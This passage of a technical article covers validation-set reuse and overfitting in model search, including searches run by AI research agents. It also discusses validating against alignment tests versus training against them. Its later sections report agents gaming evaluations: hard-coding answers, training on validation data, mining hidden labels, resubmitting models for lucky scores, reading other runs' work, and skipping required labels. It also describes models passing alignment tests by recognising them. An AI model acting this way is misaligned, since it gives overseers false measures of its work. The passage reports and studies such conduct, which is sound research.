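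If the developer needs only one learner that meets a fixed standard, Nakkiran and Błasiok's pass-or-fail test is simpler. If the search stops at the first pass, the chance of passing a learner that falls short is at most the number of attempts times the chance of a false pass on each. Suppose the standard is a true accuracy above 80%, with 20 attempts and a 5% overall risk of a false pass. The risk allowed on each attempt is then 0.25%, so a learner must score about 85% on the 500 snippets to pass. With a single attempt, 83% would be enough. Nakkiran and Błasiok advise keeping another holdout set for any figure the researcher wants to publish.

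### Scoring services, duplicates and query budgets

A developer can enforce these limits with a scoring service, a separate program that holds the verified items. It runs each submitted learner on them and returns only the agreed response. Bertran and colleagues used one in their two main experiments, so the agents' workspace did not contain the validation examples.

Competitions often publish the test items and hide only the labels. This is weaker protection, because a contestant can label the items by hand or look for their source. Hiding the items as well prevents both, and stops the developer from reading the snippets a learner got wrong. But reading failures is one of the best ways to improve a learner, so the developer can set aside a few verified snippets for that purpose and treat them as training data from then on.

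A scoring service can't undo contamination from a learner's original training, so Bertran and colleagues did not allow pretrained models on tasks where their training data might overlap with the validation set. For a developer who needs a pretrained model, the best remedy is to verify code written after the model's training data ends.

The developer should separately check for duplicates by removing comments and standardising variable names, comparing the 500 verified snippets with the 50,000 training snippets, and dropping any training snippet that matches. Dropping them loses little, because scanner labels are easy to produce. Snippets from the same project can share code and habits without being copies, so the developer should assign each project entirely to either the guide set or the test set.

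A query budget limits the information the outer loop can collect. Kaggle mainly restricts how often contestants can submit, but a daily limit doesn't cap the total. Five submissions a day for three months is about 450, nearly enough for the attack that reaches 79% by guessing. The budget should therefore cover the whole project, including colleagues' queries and every scored checkpoint.

A budget can also end a search before it finds the best settings. Some methods stop when further gains look smaller than the noise in the scores. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, one such rule for Bayesian optimisation was used with five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild. It reduced the relative loss from overtuning by about a quarter in the runs where overtuning occurred.

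### Fixed rules, full reporting and fresh items

Fixing the rules in advance prevents a developer from changing the metric, extending the search or removing awkward items after seeing disappointing results. Each such change is another choice that depends on the verified labels, and the query count won't include it. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* uses the term "cross-validation protocol" for a selection procedure whose grid of settings, number of parts and number of repeats are fixed beforehand.

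Nakkiran and Błasiok discuss the stricter practice of preregistration, in which scientists commit to their hypotheses before collecting data. Preregistration keeps the statistics valid but prevents researchers from following up on what they find. As a compromise, developers can fix the metric, the budget and the stopping rule in advance while choosing the candidates as they go.

Reporting the number of candidates lets readers estimate selection bias, though it doesn't reduce it. If a score of 84% is the best of 100 learners, about 4.5 points of it could be luck, whereas selection doesn't inflate the score of a single learner. The count should include abandoned runs and informal trials. People easily forget these, so the scoring service should keep the log.

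Replacing an overused validation set with newly verified items is the most complete remedy. What the search learned about the old labels helps on the new ones only where the same patterns hold in both. This remedy also takes the most work, since engineers must verify every new item. The new items may also be harder than the old ones, as they probably were for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the developer should score an earlier, less tuned learner on them for comparison.

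### A protocol for the 500 verified snippets

If the developer plans a fixed list of training runs, the best design is to complete them all, use all 500 snippets to choose the best one, and measure the selection procedure with the nested method, which needs no further training. The developer must then stop, because using the result to plan more runs would turn the process into an adaptive search.

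For an adaptive search, a reasonable protocol is:

1. **Clean and divide.** Remove copies from the scanner data. Put about 300 verified snippets in the guide set and 200 in the test set, choosing whole projects at random.
2. **Write down the rules.** Allow 50 queries and seven improvements. Fix the metric, and choose a baseline learner with default settings.
3. **Hide both sets.** Someone else runs the scoring service. It returns one bit per query and logs everything.
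4. **Require a minimum improvement.** A new learner has to beat the best so far by more than one standard error of the paired difference. If the two disagree on 30 of the 300 snippets, it needs at least six more correct answers.
5. **Freeze the learner.** The last learner to set a record is the final one. If the developer wants to train it further on the 300 guide snippets, this is the time to do so.
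6. **Open the test set once.** Score the final learner and the baseline on the same 200 snippets.
7. **Report the whole search.** Give the test result with its interval, the number of queries and training runs, and the way the developer divided the snippets.

The protocol has no separate selection set. A selection set of 100 snippets would leave only 200 to guide the search and could rarely show which of the good finalists is best. If two finalists disagree on a tenth of the snippets, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 3 points. The exception is a search that sets thousands of weights by gradient, because it can't use one-bit feedback and its guide score soon becomes close to a training score. The developer could then use 200 snippets for the gradients, 100 to reject clear failures and 200 for the test.

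Suppose the final learner gets 164 of the 200 test snippets right and the baseline gets 150. The final learner's accuracy is 82%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 87%. If it is right on 24 snippets that the baseline gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the baseline gets right, the gain is 7 points with a standard error of 2.9 points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be as small as 1 point or as large as 13. Narrowing that range much would take more than 200 test snippets.

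If the developer decides to continue after seeing this result, the 200 test snippets have influenced a decision and are no longer a test set. They can join the guide set, which then has 500 snippets, or become training data. The next version will need a new test set, so the developer should plan for another 200 verified snippets before starting on that version.

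## What happens when AI agents do the searching

In the protocol above, a person decides what to try after each response. An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) can now do this instead. The agent usually gets a dataset, a scoring program and a file of training code. It edits the code, trains a learner and asks for a score. It keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. It can repeat this for days without supervision.

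An agent can make hundreds of queries where a person would make a few dozen. It doesn't get tired or bored, so it may run another fifty experiments after a gain too small to interest a researcher. It also writes its own code, so it isn't limited to a list of settings and can average earlier learners, try a hundred random seeds, train on any file it finds, or exploit a mistake in the scoring program. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle came mostly from human researchers, so they don't establish how far to trust a score that an agent has repeatedly tried to improve.

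### Agents that saw only scores

Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, and the researchers kept a second set of the same size that no agent saw. On each task, an "explorer" agent running on Claude Opus ran up to several hundred experiments and got back one number per query. On all eight tasks, its validation results stayed close to its results on the unseen data throughout.

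The researchers then tested how well a short description of the explorer's strategy could reproduce its results. The explorer set a new best score 41 times across the eight tasks. For each of these checkpoints, another agent condensed the strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new "reproducer" agent then trained its own learner using this description and the training data, without the validation data or the explorer's code. At 38 of the 41 checkpoints, the reproducer's validation result was within 5% of the explorer's, or better. The other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the description left out important details. Allowing 64 tokens also gave 38 of 41.

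The descriptions were terse and technical. One of the longer ones named a small pretrained language model to fine-tune, an optimiser, a learning rate and a batch size, and little else. In a language-modelling run, the explorer made about 30 unusual choices, yet a 16-token description was enough for reproducers to match its result. An 8-token description left out the batch size and some other settings, and performance fell sharply. Reproducers given an empty description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the successful reproducers weren't just rediscovering the strategy from general knowledge.

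This supports Arora and Zhang's explanation that reused benchmarks stay reliable because a short message is enough to specify a good model. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 500 bits, as much information as the developer's 500 labels. The bound for such a message is 19 points with 5,000 validation items and 60 points with 500. Bertran and colleagues point out that real descriptions use a small technical shorthand, so they carry far less than the maximum. A description full of labels would also have been useless to a reproducer with no validation items to match them to.

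The 5% margin is relative, so if the explorer scores 80%, a reproducer at 76% still passes. Overfitting of two or three points could therefore go unnoticed in this test. The comparison with unseen data is more precise. In the runs with one-bit feedback, the final gaps on the five classification tasks ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

One-bit feedback also did as well as full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks, with three runs of each kind. The agents were mostly choosing between approaches that differed a lot, and a yes or no is enough for that. With 500 validation items instead of 5,000, noise would hide more of the useful differences under either kind of feedback.

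### Agents that could open the validation data

The 38 overfitted checkpoints out of 102 mentioned earlier come from a second experiment, in which Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score. For some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels that a learner could memorise to raise its score.

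The agents found that the quickest way to get a high score was to train on the validation examples. Some fine-tuned on them at the end, and others mixed them into the training set from the start.

The researchers repeated the reproduction test on these checkpoints, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. They flagged a checkpoint as suspicious if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This criterion identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but also flagged 6 of the other 64.

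The perfect detection rate is partly a result of the setup. A learner that has trained on the validation set has an advantage that no reproducer without that set can match, however good the description. The experiment shows that the test catches agents that train on the validation data. It is still unknown whether the test would catch an agent that slowly overfits through scores alone, because the main experiments produced no clear case of that.

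The test is still useful to the developer with 500 verified snippets, because it needs no new labels. Suppose an agent works overnight and reports a learner that scores 88% on those snippets. The developer then gives the scanner data and a 32-token description to a fresh agent, whose learner scores 81%. If the two learners disagree on a tenth of the snippets, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, so the 7-point difference isn't luck. Either the description omits something important or the first learner's score depends on information it shouldn't have had, and the developer needs to read the code to find out which.

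### Inconsistent scoring or overfitting

Earlier research agents often improved for some hours and then got worse. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that the cause was the scoring rather than overfitting, the usual explanation. Each agent split the data itself and reported its own validation score, so a mediocre candidate could win because its split was easy or its scoring code had a bug.

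Before a search starts, AIRA2, a research agent built at Meta, divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for a search set and 10% for a selection set. A separate program, rather than the agents, scores each candidate on the search set, and the agents get the score but never the labels. When the search ends, AIRA2 uses the selection set to choose the final candidate.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 past Kaggle competitions. They measured its percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten:

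| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels and one fixed split | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own splits and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points, so the advantage of hidden scoring is clear at both times, even though the system had a fifth less training data. With the agents' own scoring, two more days of work brought no improvement.

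Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier systems came from inconsistent evaluation, not memorised data. Their main evidence is that it made little difference whether the final candidate was chosen by its score on the search set or on the untouched selection set. If the agents had badly overfitted the search set, its scores would have favoured the candidates that fitted it best, and choosing by selection-set scores would have given noticeably better results. Test performance also kept rising over the 72 hours when the choice was based on search-set scores.

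This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but it can't rule out a milder kind. Both sets are used to choose from the same pool of candidates, so if the search has tuned all the later candidates to the search set to about the same degree, using the selection set won't find a better one. The selection set is also small in some competitions, so noise may offset some of the benefit of its independence. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing time.

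The gain of 15 to 20 points doesn't isolate the effect of a consistent split, either, because hidden scoring also stopped agents from inflating their results and removed bugs in the agents' scoring code. One such bug gave perfect validation scores on any split, which ruined the rest of the search.

Much of what the paper calls evaluation noise is selection bias, which is larger when each candidate has its own split, as with reshuffling. The developer can limit this bias by scoring every learner on the same verified snippets, using a scoring service the agent can't edit.

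### How large the gaps are

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run. The agents all used the same language model and saw only validation results. The paper rescaled each task's results so that the worst and best possible are 1 apart. On a task scored by accuracy, a difference of 0.01 is therefore one percentage point.

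Each agent's average improvement on test data was between 0.13 and 0.19, and its average validation-test gap was between 0.025 and 0.045. The gap was 13% of the improvement for the agent that improved most and about 30% for two of the weaker agents, so most of the improvement was real. The gap also counts differences in either direction, so sampling noise would produce some gap even without overfitting. One of the six agents keeps any edit that raises the validation score, and its gap of 0.033 was in the middle of the range.

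Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a longer search in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the loop scored them all on the same validation set. With 2,000 validation items, keeping the best-scoring change in each round raised true accuracy by 7.0 points on average, and the validation score overstated that gain by 0.43 points. With 10,000 items the overstatement was 0.15 points. If it grows in proportion to the standard error as the set shrinks, it would be about 0.9 points with 500 items, which is still small compared with the gain.

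The individual steps were less reliable than the final result. With 2,000 items, 75 of about 390 accepted changes, or 19%, brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples. A developer therefore can't rely on the record of accepted changes to tell which of an agent's edits helped.

Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, which reports to the agent only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It made no false acceptances in 60 runs and ended with about the same accuracy as the best-score rule. But a simpler rule also removed most of the errors. It accepted a change only if the change passed an ordinary paired test at the 5% level, with no correction for repeated use. With 2,000 items, 4 out of about 190 acceptances were false, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring a clear lead.

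REUSE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every accepted change is a real improvement, but its test is hard to pass with only 500 items. Suppose the agent proposes one learner per round, half of the 5% error allowance goes to this test, and each new learner disagrees with the current best on 50 of the 500 snippets. In the first round, the new learner must be right on at least 35 of those 50. By round 50, after three acceptances, it must be right on at least 47, a share that few real improvements reach.

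The gaps look much larger when the final test differs in kind from the validation set. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents edited training code and prompts on four language-model tasks. After 300 steps, the gains on the validation measure were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on other benchmarks. On one task, where the agent was improving the fine-tuning of a small model on school mathematics, the model gained 11.7 points on the validation questions and about 4.4 on science questions and harder mathematics. The shortfall may be partly overfitting and partly specialisation, since better training on school mathematics needn't help with science. Testing on new school mathematics problems would have separated the two.

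For comparison, He and colleagues also drew edits at random from a list that the language model had written at the start, and kept those that improved the score. On the same mathematics task, these random edits gained 5.6 points on the validation questions and about 4.1 on the other benchmarks. The adaptive search had doubled the validation gain but added almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The pattern was similar on the other three tasks.

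The researchers also tried checking a second benchmark every ten steps and undoing recent edits when its score fell too far behind. With this check, 62% of the validation gain carried over to benchmarks that no part of the system had used, up from 41%. The share rose to 74% when they also steered the agent towards kinds of edit it had neglected.

### Very small validation sets

All the validation sets so far have had hundreds or thousands of items. An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) used a set of only six, each an AI model. Researchers wanted to estimate a new model's score on 107 computer tasks by running it on only 32. They gave a coding agent the six models' results and let it write methods for choosing the 32 tasks and predicting the full score. They scored each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring its error on the sixth, repeating this with each model held out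 in turn.

As the agent tried 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent knew nothing about, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One test model can't show exactly how good the final method is, but it does show that the near-perfect validation result didn't carry over. The method's score included cross-validation, but this didn't help because the agent kept using the result to choose methods.

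*Build, Don't Play* (2026) reports a milder case, in which agents developed a program to play the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions was 1.2 to 2.1 points better on the random seeds used to choose it, but 0.7 points worse on new seeds.

The same project also had a much larger false gain. One version of the program looked ahead by playing out copies of the current game, which seemed to raise its rate of first places by 23.6 points. The copies included the state of the random-number generator, so they used the same random draws that the real game was about to produce. When the researchers reset the generator in each copy, the gain vanished. Testing on any number of games with new seeds would not have exposed the error, because the copies would have matched the upcoming draws in those games too.

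### Agents that could see the answers

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a task from a real product. A person recites from the Quran, speech-recognition software produces a noisy transcript, and a program must identify the verses recited and where each one starts and ends. The researchers had 258 transcripts with checked answers. Each agent made three attempts, limited to an hour or 30 experiments. The score measured error, with 0 for a perfect program and 2 for one that never answers.

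In the first study, the agents improved their programs on the same transcripts that determined the score, and after each experiment they received a report listing the correct verses for every miss. Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. But the three Codex programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Claude Code's programs had no hard-coded verse numbers. The instructions didn't forbid hard-coding.

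For the second study, the researchers put 107 transcripts aside as a test set and removed the correct answers from the reports. They also told both agents about the test set and isolated each run from the others. This time no program contained hard-coded verse numbers:

| Run | Error on the 151 development transcripts | Error on the test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
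| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The large gap for the second Codex run comes from one mistake. Only two of the test transcripts weren't recitations, and misjudging one of them adds 0.5 to the error. Without that mistake, the gap would be 0.043.

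The other two Codex runs had larger gaps than any Claude Code run, yet their test errors were among the lowest. Codex had kept reducing the development error long after this stopped helping on new transcripts, but without visible harm. This resembles meta-overfitting without overtuning. The researchers had expected Codex, the heavier optimiser, to do worse on the test set.

Four things changed between the two studies, so the results can't show which of them stopped the memorising. Information also leaked in ways nobody had planned for. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read another agent's unfinished solution, and Claude Code twice saved notes addressed to future runs. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs from the second study and gave every new run a fresh copy of the project with no history. Shared notes also undermine a query budget, because they turn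 separate runs into one long search.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

The largest published test of this kind is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which used the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and the weak one had half a billion parameters while the strong one had 4 billion. Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the performance gap, compared with 0.97 for the agents' best method.

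The 0.97 is a validation score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that the agents had no access to the true labels but could submit predictions on the test items to a scoring service as often as they liked. It acknowledges that this in effect made the test set a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also recovered some of the hidden labels from the scores.

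Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks. The earlier protocol's limit of 50 queries would be loose by this standard, though that protocol returns one bit per query, while this service returned a number.

Lucky seeds could inflate the developer's score. If an agent trains the same learner with 50 seeds, and any two results disagree on 25 of the 500 snippets, the best of the 50 would score about 1.6 points too high on average. Retraining with a new seed removes this bias without using any new labels. But if each generation has learned from the last generation's winner, the developer has to rerun the whole chain.

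To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to new datasets. They left the methods unchanged but tuned the settings, which may have slightly inflated the results. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice what the best human-tuned method recovered on code. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the results worse on code. The best method was a real advance, but its score on the original task was a poor guide to its value on code.

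Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, this method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiments, so the trial didn't test the method behind the 0.97. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning result had vanished in production. The researchers suspect that the method failed because it relies on the model's initial preferences, which gave too weak a signal in the larger model. That would be a failure to transfer, which could happen even if the original score contained no overfitting.

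On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it. On the coding task, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. Both ignored the weak model's labels, which they were supposed to use, and Anthropic disqualified them. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the data also did well on the harder test problems, so a separate test set wouldn't have exposed them, and somebody had to read what the agents had done. The same difficulty arises when agents work on safety benchmarks, as in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

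### Giving an agent the 500 snippets

An agent can use up a budget of 50 verified queries in one evening, and many of those queries would be used on learners that don't work. The developer can avoid this by setting aside a few thousand of the scanner-labelled snippets for the agent to use freely. Scanner labels are too unreliable to rank good learners, but they are enough to identify a learner that crashes or calls everything secure. The agent then uses verified queries only on finished candidates.

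The scoring service prevents the agent from accessing the verified snippets, as in the earlier protocol. Each run should also start from a clean copy of the project, without notes or version history from earlier runs. Agents that share their findings need to share one budget.

When the search ends, the developer can ask a fresh agent to rebuild the winning learner from a short description, with a new random seed, and score the result on the 300 guide snippets. Someone should also read the winning code for shortcuts and for any use of data it shouldn't have. Both checks come before the developer opens the 200 test snippets. If the rebuilt learner scores well below the original and the developer sends the agent back to search again, that score counts as one more query to the guide set and belongs in the log.

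## Validating against an alignment test compared with training against it

The verified labels discussed so far record whether an answer is correct. Developers also want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend even when nobody is checking. No label records this directly, so developers use alignment tests, such as questions that tempt a model to lie, which can give wrong results. They can use such a test as held-out feedback, discarding models that fail it, or they can train the model to pass it.

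### MacDermott's argument

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses differ in kind, and that validation isn't just a gentler form of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post on which measures belong in training, summarises the argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. The alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It is also easy to get round, because a tiny change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes.

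Suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. For a misaligned model, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is a tiny change that makes it pass but leaves it misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott considers this outcome likely but not proven, since nobody can be sure which path training will take.

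Now suppose the developer runs the test only after training, throws away any model that fails, and trains another from a new idea on the list. Of every 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 give misaligned models, and 9 of those pass. Half the passing models are therefore aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs on average to get a model that passes.

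Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

If the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and an aligned model is 9 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, then the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test pushes that ratio towards 1, while discarding models that fail leaves it at 9. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence works well, but if a poster announces the sentence and offers a prize, people who speak no French will look it up.

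Discarding models that fail a test does little good if the test is weak. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Passing seven such tests would raise it to 56%, but only if a misaligned model that passes one test is no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that evidence about alignment is often this independent. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rest on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

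### Ideas that fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that each idea has an independent chance of working. One objection to MacDermott was that real ideas come from the same research community and depend on the same facts about AI, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

This makes a large difference. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that alignment is fairly easy and half the ideas work, and otherwise it is hard and none of them work. The average chance that an idea works is still 10%. If the developer keeps discarding models until one passes, that model has a 90% chance of being aligned in the easy case and no chance in the hard case, so its overall chance is 18%.

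The number of discarded models now also matters. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If five fail and the sixth passes, the chance is about 6%, because repeated failures make the hard case more likely. So a developer who discards failing models needs to report how many there were. MacDermott agreed that the method helps only when some ideas work and others don't.

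The developer must also have the resources to discard failed models and train again. In the original example, there is a 55% chance that three training runs in a row all fail. A model that fails the test has only about a 1% chance of being aligned, so releasing it anyway would be unwise.

Companies sometimes discard a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed the decision to the press (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed the limits of its task. How much such a decision protects users depends on what the company trains next. If it uses a different training idea, the next model is a new draw from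 the list, but if it adjusts the same training until the scores improve, it is running an adaptive search.

### Adjusting an idea until it passes

MacDermott acknowledges that developers rarely pick ideas at random and use earlier scores to choose what to try next. The effect of this depends on what they do with a failed idea.

Suppose the developer doesn't discard it, but makes a small change, such as a new random seed or a slightly different mix of data, and tests the result again. In the worst case, these changes never affect whether the model is aligned and only give the test another independent chance to be wrong. With r tries, a misaligned idea gets through with probability 1 − 0.9ʳ and an aligned one with probability 1 − 0.1ʳ:

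| Tries allowed per idea | Ideas that eventually pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 47% | 21% |
| 10 | 69% | 15% |
| 20 | 89% | 11% |

With 20 tries, the result is almost as bad as training on the test, although the test has never contributed to a gradient step.

The developer can't tell from the rising pass rate alone whether the ideas have improved. If 47% of ideas passed because the ideas were better, and the test's error rates hadn't changed, 88% of the passing models would be aligned. In the table, the pass rate is also 47%, but only 21% of the passing models are aligned. To distinguish these situations, the developer needs a second test that the search has never used.

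Most adaptive searches are probably less harmful than this. A change made after a failure may fix the failure's real cause. If the developer builds new ideas on those that passed, half of the new ideas start from an aligned model, so the share of aligned candidates rises. MacDermott also points out that overfitting to a validation set is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. The studies of reused benchmarks support this, at least for human researchers with large test sets.

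The test's error rates can also change without any search, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. If half of all misaligned models do this, and the rest pass 10% of the time as before, a passing model has only a 15% chance of being aligned, even if the developer has discarded every model that failed. New questions in the same style wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too. A reply to MacDermott suggested applying the test earlier in training, when the model is less able to recognise it. Discarding a model at that stage also wastes less computation, but later training could still change the behaviour of a model that passed.

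### When training on the test is better

The same reply disputed the idea that a good test should always stay out of training. Training on a test can make it worse at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones, but it can also raise the share of models that are aligned. Under Bayes' rule, both affect the chance that a model that passes is aligned. In MacDermott's example, discarding models that fail gives a 50% chance of alignment. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, it would be the better choice even if every model then passed, and the developer would need only one training run. With the weak test, training would only have to raise the share from 1% to just over 2% to be the better choice.

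The disagreement is mainly about whether training on a test improves the model's behaviour in general or only its score on that test. The answer probably varies by test, and the developer can't learn it from that score.

Some tests do harm whether they are used for validation or for training. The reply gives the example of a test that favours models which admit few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small flaws will admit them, while a dishonest one can deny having any. Misaligned models may then pass more often than aligned ones, in which case a pass is evidence against alignment.

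*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some measures of good behaviour in training and reserving others for evaluation. Companies already train models on imperfect measures, such as a judge's opinion of whether an answer looks good, and the post argues that this has worked fairly well so far.

A reserved test is most useful if its mistakes differ from those of the tests used in training. Suppose training has made every model pass the first test, and 10% of them are aligned. If a second test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones, a model that passes it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the second test instead passes 60% of the misaligned models because it makes many of the same mistakes as the first, the chance is 14%.

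### Benchmarks to guide, choose and measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner divided their measures this way. Teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce one alignment failure at a time in small open models. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions.

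Three to five benchmarks guided each search, with about 200 questions in each on average. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap closed:

(new score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so it couldn't win by neglecting one benchmark.

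The researchers then chose one of the leading methods using a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, which covered the same kind of failure in a different setting. Finally, they measured the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. They didn't use Petri scores to select anything. These evaluations correspond to the guide, selection and test sets described earlier, except that they also differ in the kinds of questions they contain.

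The best method for each failure closed this much of the gap on the benchmarks that guided the search:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
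| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
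| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's beliefs instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

These validation scores are each the best of 44 to 221 attempts, so selection bias makes them somewhat too high. Even so, the top method from each search beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods made the models safer on almost every failure at each conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

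The later part of the search may have added little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different points in the ranking. On a scale where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winner's lead on the benchmarks brought little or no extra safety in the audit, though the researchers say that four methods per failure are too few to show that the gains had stopped.

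### How the search could have misled

When only one benchmark guided the search, the methods mostly failed to generalise. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it had optimised. On two others that normally guide the search, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Yet it closed 69% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so researchers relying on the hidden benchmark alone would have concluded that the method worked in general.

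They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not used, its winner's average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some agents also tried to exploit noise in the scoring. After the runs, a monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, a form of the repeated trying in the table above. One lucky resubmission of an already effective method reached the top three, but no cheating attempt became a reported result. A scoring service could prevent gains from resubmission by storing each model's first score and returning it every time.

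The checks for side effects were also limited by their size. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the methods didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but the full paper is more cautious. A check with 200 instruction-following tasks could reliably detect only drops of at least about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

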